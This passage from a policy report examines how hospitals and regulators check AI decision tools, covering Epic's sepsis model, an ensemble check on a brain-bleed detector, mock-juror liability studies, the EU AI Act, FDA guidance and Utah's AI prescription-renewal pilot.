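The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 4,300 patients to find 86 who do.

| Fall in sensitivity | Patients with the condition | All patients, at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80%, old figure known exactly | 86 | 4,300 |
| 90% to 80%, old figure estimated from an equal sample | 199 in each period | 9,950 in each period |
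| 90% to 85%, old figure known exactly | 316 | 15,800 |

A clinic that sees 100 patients a week would take 43 weeks to see 4,300. In that time, software with a sensitivity of 80% would miss about 17 of the 86 patients with the disease, instead of about 9. Someone would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient, including those the software classified as healthy.

Sampling reduces the work but also the number of misses found. If reviewers read 10% of the files, the share that the EDPS checklist suggests for decision logs, they would find about two of the 17 missed patients. Two cases may be enough to prompt a question, but they can't show a trend.

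If reviewers find no dangerous advice in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, using the conventional 95% confidence limit. Penda's early audit found no unsafe replies among the 100 it checked, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient records software for more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

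Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

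The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition wasn't the clinically useful one. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't calibrated the model for their own patients and had ignored two published studies of it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

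An alert is most useful when the clinician hasn't already acted. About 12% of flagged patients in the 2021 validation had sepsis, but only 183, or one flagged patient in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. In the simple model, this smaller share is closer to the relevant one, because a flag can correct a decision only if the decision was wrong. A false sepsis alert may take only a few minutes at the bedside, so one in 38 could still be worthwhile, but staff would have had to examine nearly a fifth of all patients to get that benefit.

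A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much the model's measured accuracy depends on when each score was made. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that accuracy was 87% using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% using data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicions, so an auditor who ignored the timestamps could credit the software with what the doctors had already worked out.

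#### The replacement

Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The critical study appeared in June 2021, so it can't have prompted that work, though it may have added pressure. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients.

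Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new models on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model triggered alerts while the old one ran without triggering any, so the two could be compared on the same patients, with each set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Range across the four health systems | Old model | New model |
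|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its patients with sepsis.

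Large health systems can run this kind of test quickly. MetroHealth in Cleveland recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in about 55 weeks, so it would reach the 86 cases in the sample-size example in under three weeks. A small hospital would have to wait much longer or pool its data with other hospitals.

As with the court, some outcomes are missing here. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the software and the doctors both missed a case and nobody treated it, they counted the patient as not having sepsis. An alert that leads to treatment before any organ fails can also look like a false alarm, because the patient never meets the definition of sepsis.

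As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Publishing the fault was not enough to get the old model replaced everywhere.

### Checking one AI with others

An AI tool can be checked without waiting years for an outside study. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to look for bleeding in brain scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial detector cleared by the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices. The method doesn't need access to the detector's inner workings or a radiologist's verdict on each scan. The five models can run while the radiologist reads the image, and disagreement gives her a reason to look more closely.

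The researchers tested the idea on 2,919 stored scans.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, since it accompanied 77% of the detector's errors. In the remaining 138 errors, all five models made the same mistake as the detector. The paper's breakdown of these errors matches its dataset only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's answer. On that reading, 117 of the 138 were real bleeds that all six models missed.

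If each of the five models had independently been wrong on a fifth of the scans that the detector got wrong, all five would have been wrong on about one in 3,000 of those scans. They were all wrong on nearly one in four, mostly because they all misclassified very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding. A radiologist has more reason to relax when she sees six models agree than when she sees only one model's answer, and Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

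Flagging a scan whenever a single model disagreed would send too many scans for a closer look, so the researchers set stricter triggers. When the detector reported a bleed, they flagged the scan if no more than two of the five models agreed. When it reported no bleed, they flagged the scan only if none agreed. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy, assuming the radiologist is always right on closer inspection, followed by the rate of unnecessary reviews.

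| Share of scans with a bleed | Detector reported a bleed | Detector reported no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% gain, 0.89% unnecessary | 3.4% gain, 1.1% unnecessary |
| 15% | 11% gain, 0.45% unnecessary | 1.4% gain, 1.3% unnecessary |
| 5% | 38% gain, 0.14% unnecessary | 0.41% gain, 1.4% unnecessary |

Where bleeds are rare, the five models are very good at identifying the detector's false alarms but add little when it reports no bleed. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would review roughly three or four scans unnecessarily for each missed bleed she found. Many hospitals would accept that, because a missed bleed can be fatal and a second look takes minutes.

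This is another real-time check, but the same data can help later review. A hospital could track how often the models agree each week and investigate a sudden fall, which may come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients. That would be much faster than collecting thousands of scans with confirmed answers. But the agreement rate wouldn't show which model had become worse, and it might not change at all if a new scanner led all six models to make the same mistakes.

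### How many hospitals check their software

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. Of those hospitals, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some models after introducing them, and 58% reported doing so for all or most of their models.

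These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, usually through their chief information officer, and a hospital could answer yes after a single check. Another 18% said they didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after they were introduced. If the person who knows most about a hospital's software doesn't know, the results of any monitoring are unlikely to influence how staff use it.

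Responsibility is also often shared. Three quarters of hospitals using predictive AI named more than one group as accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee or department heads. Several groups may catch more problems than one would, or each may assume that another is checking.

The survey covered risk scores and similar tools, so it doesn't show how hospitals monitor the chatbots and note-reading assistants that have spread since. Fang and colleagues say that hospitals commonly don't monitor radiology AI tools after installing them. When hospitals do check, they usually compare a small sample of the tools' outputs with labels radiologists added by hand.

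### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed

A lawsuit is also a form of later review, and the people judging the decision know that someone was harmed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

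*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from AZmed, which sells radiology software, gives some of the exact percentages. The results in the brain-bleed case were:

| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| It also found no bleed | 50% |
| It also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
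| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, and jurors learned that half its positive results were false | 49% |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. When an AI caught the bleed, her risk of losing rose by 17 percentage points, but telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed the entire increase. In the chest case, 79% of jurors found against her when the AI had caught the abnormality, compared with 64% when it hadn't.

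Patients sue over harm, so juries hear about only some of the cases in which a radiologist rejects an AI's finding. Nobody sues when she correctly dismisses a false alarm. If she accepts one, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to end in court than a missed bleed. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when she thinks they are wrong.

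In the simple model, that fear raises both a and b, because she heeds more correct flags and more false ones. Suppose a rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. At an error rate of 10%, the check corrects 56 errors per 1,000 decisions and creates 27, for a net reduction of 29 errors instead of 39. But if a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the extra caution does more good than harm. Fear of being sued does the most harm where accepting bad advice is dangerous, for example when it leads to an operation.

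A smaller experiment suggests that radiologists can reduce the penalty by reading a scan twice. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk*, 282 participants read about a similar case. When the AI had flagged the scan, 75% found the radiologist at fault if she had read it once, and 53% if she had read it twice (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). It is unknown whether a second reading would also protect her when the AI misses the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026).

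The second reading may have impressed jurors because it suggested that the radiologist was careful, whether or not it would have improved the diagnosis. A hospital that records each radiologist's view before and after the AI's advice would have similar evidence that she considered the warning. Records of how often the AI is wrong could also help her, since those figures changed jurors' minds in the larger experiment.

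Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults. The researchers concluded that doctors who accept an AI's advice to give non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. Along with Bernstein's results, this gives doctors another reason to follow the AI's advice.

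These experiments measured the opinions of people reading short descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors. They didn't measure whether radiologists change their decisions in response. Public attitudes may also shift. Bernstein says in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that perceptions of AI are changing quickly along with the technology.

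A hospital controls which files its own reviewers read, but not which cases reach a jury. If reviewers read only overrides that ended badly, staff will have the same reason to follow the software that lawsuits give them. If reviewers also read a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the advice, without seeing the outcomes, they could find false alarms that staff should have rejected.

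## What rules and supervised pilots require

Hospitals can mostly choose whether to check an AI's advice before or after a decision, but regulators have begun to limit that choice. A European Union law will require both kinds of check for some systems. American rules for medical software depend largely on whether a clinician can judge the advice for herself. A Utah state agency is letting a company whose AI renews prescriptions move in stages from checks before a decision to checks afterwards.

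### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting staff or deciding who gets public benefits, and the AI in many medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
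| 14 (human oversight) | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 26 (use) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months |
| 12 (logs) | Provider | Build in automatic recording of events |
| 72 (monitoring after sale) | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |

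*Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It does not require anyone to check every decision, except when software identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces to a database. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

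Hospitals and recruiters don't have to comply with the first three articles yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. The National Law Review reports that the law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

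The start date of Article 72 is less clear. The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also in Chapter III, so a regulator would probably struggle to enforce the article before those rules apply.

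EU data protection law already covers fully automated decisions such as loan refusals. The applicant can usually give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. This is a form of later review, but it happens only if she asks.

Official guidance is still incomplete. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidelines on transparency and on which systems are high-risk. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has its own advice on Article 14, the *Human Oversight Guideline*. Commission guidance on monitoring after sale was still due in July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

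#### Awareness of automation bias

Experiments provide little evidence that the duty to keep people aware of automation bias would reduce that bias. In the experiments described earlier, students followed faulty software after a warning, and doctors did so after 20 hours of training. Awareness may still help a little, but a provider could meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual without changing the error rate.

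Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider controls what appears on the screen and when, while the deployer decides how many cases each person must finish in an hour and whether a manager complains when someone overrides the software. Even with a well-designed system, people in an understaffed office can still approve cases carelessly.

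Regulators could test the oversight itself. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, or run an experiment that involves planting wrong recommendations and counting how many of them people catch.

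Such an experiment can be fairly small. Suppose the standard is that overseers catch at least 80% of wrong recommendations. Catching 90 out of 100 planted errors would pass, because the 95% confidence interval starts at about 83%. Catching 45 out of 50 would narrowly fail, because the interval starts at about 79%. The test would also need to include sound recommendations.

#### Lighter rules for software that comments afterwards

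Timing also affects whether a stand-alone system counts as high-risk. Article 6 exempts some software that poses no significant risk, including software meant to improve the result of work a person has already completed. It also exempts software that looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, provided it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of checking whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

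The lawmakers seem to have assumed that people who have already made up their minds are less easily influenced by the AI. Fogliato and colleagues' study provides some support for this, since radiologists relied on the AI less when they had to answer first. But a false alarm can still lead them to change a sound decision, so having people decide first doesn't by itself make a system safe. The exemption also excludes any system on the Act's list that profiles individuals. Such systems remain high-risk, and they would include most software that assesses job applicants.

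#### Logs that are too short

The minimum period for keeping logs can be shorter than a reviewer needs. The clinic in the earlier example needed 43 weeks of cases to detect a fall in the software's sensitivity. If it deleted its logs after six months, it would never have more than about 26 weeks of them.

Article 12 requires records that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Without that record, a reviewer can't tell whether the person agreed with the advice or just copied it, so a deployer that wants to know whether its oversight works will have to record more than Article 12 requires.

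### The American test for medical software

In the United States, the first question is whether decision support counts as a medical device. If it does, the FDA regulates it and can require evidence before the company sells it. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, for example from a patient's record.
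3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition determines who guards against the software's errors. If a doctor can see that the software recommends a lower dose because of a kidney test, she can check the test and the guideline herself. If the software gives only a score, she has to trust it, so someone else should have tested it first.

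The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January to replace a version published on 6 January. It isn't legally binding, but companies use it to decide whether they need the agency's permission. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth condition by disclosing which patients the software is for, what information it needs, and, in plain language, how they developed and validated it.

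The agency also considers whether the clinician has time to review the software's advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", and the National Law Review notes that the term could cover many health care settings. Software that warns of sepsis is a likely example. The rule therefore puts more weight on testing the software in advance when clinicians have little chance to check its advice.

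The law's weakness is that it depends on whether the software is designed to let clinicians check its advice, and clinicians who can check often don't, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' study showed. Language models make the problem harder because they can write a persuasive reason for a wrong recommendation, and a clinician who reads that reason may be no closer to finding the error.

The 2026 guidance is more open than the 2022 version to exempt software giving a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A single answer is quicker to read and easier to accept without thinking.

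Exempt software is also not covered by the FDA's rules for reporting injuries caused by devices, so hospitals have to do the later review themselves. In the 2024 survey, nearly a fifth of hospitals using predictive AI could not say whether anyone was doing it.

### An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows software made by the company Doctronic to authorise prescription renewals itself, rather than only advise on them. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, all parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once for up to another year.

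A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. If everything fits the guidelines, it authorises a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

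| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase 1 the AI only advises, because a physician has to approve each renewal. From phase 2 the AI decides, and physicians only review its decisions. A pharmacist still sees every prescription before the patient gets the drug, knows that an AI issued it, and can send it to a physician.

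Press accounts of the thresholds differ from the signed agreement, which is the more reliable source, though the state can amend it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions per drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check 10% of cases in phase 2.

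#### How much 250 patients can show

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. But the agreement only lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and sets no pass mark for them.

If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they still had found none after all 1,250 patients in phases 1 and 2, the highest plausible rate would be about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

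Those limits are averages over very different medicines. The approved list has 192 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug. A few common drugs will account for most requests, and some riskier ones may not come up at all before physicians stop checking in advance. The list includes both melatonin and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous for people with certain heart conditions. A threshold for each drug, or at least for each level of risk, would be safer. Antihistamines could then move quickly to later review, while physicians kept checking blood thinner requests in advance.

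Sampling in phase 3 would find common faults but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were dangerous, a 10% sample would include at least one of the five in about 41% of months, and a 5% sample in about 23%. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every interaction, which would help if that model doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI it reviews.

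#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians supported the AI in 97% of cases. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons.

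Out of 100 requests, a first physician questioned six or seven renewals, and about two still had no physician's support after the second review. If the other 28 cases were all clinical escalations, about nine were unnecessary. The software seems to err mostly on the side of caution, which is right for a new system.

The 97% figure overstates agreement, though, because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had doubts about. That step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second physicians often disagreed with the first, and some would presumably have questioned renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

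The company's proposal had cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the pilot's 91% is more relevant, even though it comes from a small sample.

The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and classed disagreements between AI and clinicians as at most "minor-to-moderate" risks. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the software. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

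#### The critics and what changed

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or poorly suited treatment for months or years.

The state refused, saying a physician was already reviewing every renewal. That answers the critics' concern about phase 1, but they were also worried about later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time, and argues that agreement rates by themselves don't show that an AI is safe to work alone. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may agree because she trusts it. Doctronic could test for this by having some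 physicians decide before they see the recommendation.

Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Covington notes that the agency's decision-support guidance doesn't address software for patients.

Utah's later pilots suggest that the criticism had some effect. The state approved three more in October 2026, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that it is bringing in outside evaluators. One of the new pilots lets Nolla Health's software write new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, the next 400 patients' weekly after the AI sends them, and at least 10% each month from then on.

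HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) adds that Nolla met the licensing board before launch, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The other two companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight. Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Nolla's thresholds are lower than Doctronic's although its software does more. This is reasonable if the number of checks depends on the harm a mistake could do, since the most likely side effect of an acne cream is irritated skin.

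### Whether human oversight can do its job

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that laws such as the AI Act rely on oversight that people usually can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found little evidence that people could provide this oversight. They tend to defer to the algorithm in some cases and override it badly in others.

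His second point is that a rule intended to limit bad algorithms may help them spread. Once a policy gives a person the final decision, an agency can adopt a flawed tool more easily, since the person is supposed to catch its errors. If she misses one, the agency and the software company can blame her.

Green proposes that before an institution adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and provide experimental evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the algorithm would need democratic approval.

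The evidence since 2022 supports his proposal better than his pessimism. The judge in Dane County and the social workers in Colorado seem to have used their algorithms well, while most judges in the larger bail study overrode theirs badly. Nobody could have predicted how a particular court or agency would do, which is a good reason to test oversight before relying on it.

The best evidence, however, comes from real use. The Colorado county ran a randomised trial on live cases and learned that its score helped. A strict ban on untested tools would have prevented that trial. A staged pilot is a reasonable compromise if the institution sets the pass marks beforehand and lets outsiders examine the plan. Utah had several medical professionals review Doctronic's plan before launch, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, but the state didn't consult the licensing board, and the agreement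 set no pass marks.

#### Reasons to keep a person that don't depend on accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. A person who makes or approves a decision can be held responsible for it, the person affected can argue with her, and she may have information about the case that the software lacks. These reasons could justify keeping her even if she doesn't lower the error rate.

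A clinician is responsible for a decision only if she had a real chance to make it. Utah's agreement protects a clinician from professional discipline when she is merely the named prescriber for a renewal and relies on the AI. That is fair to her, since she may never have looked at the case. But the patient can then learn very little about who is responsible from her name on the prescription. The agreement still preserves the patient's right to seek compensation from Doctronic, which is more useful than a signature from someone who made no decision.

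**Contestability** can be provided after a decision, without a person checking every case in advance. Someone refused a benefit needs an official who will reconsider the claim and can reverse the refusal. This works less well for mistakes that people don't notice. A patient will probably complain if a request is refused, but may not realise that a renewed drug is unsuitable and may be pleased that renewing it was easy.

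**Knowledge of the individual case** is the strongest argument for involving a person before the decision. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. The social workers in Colorado had heard the new allegation, which their algorithm didn't use.

But a person can add this knowledge only if she has access to it. In Doctronic's reported results, reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. A family doctor might refuse to renew a drug that causes dizziness because she remembers that her patient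 has been falling, while a reviewer who has never met the patient would approve it if the AI hadn't asked about falls.
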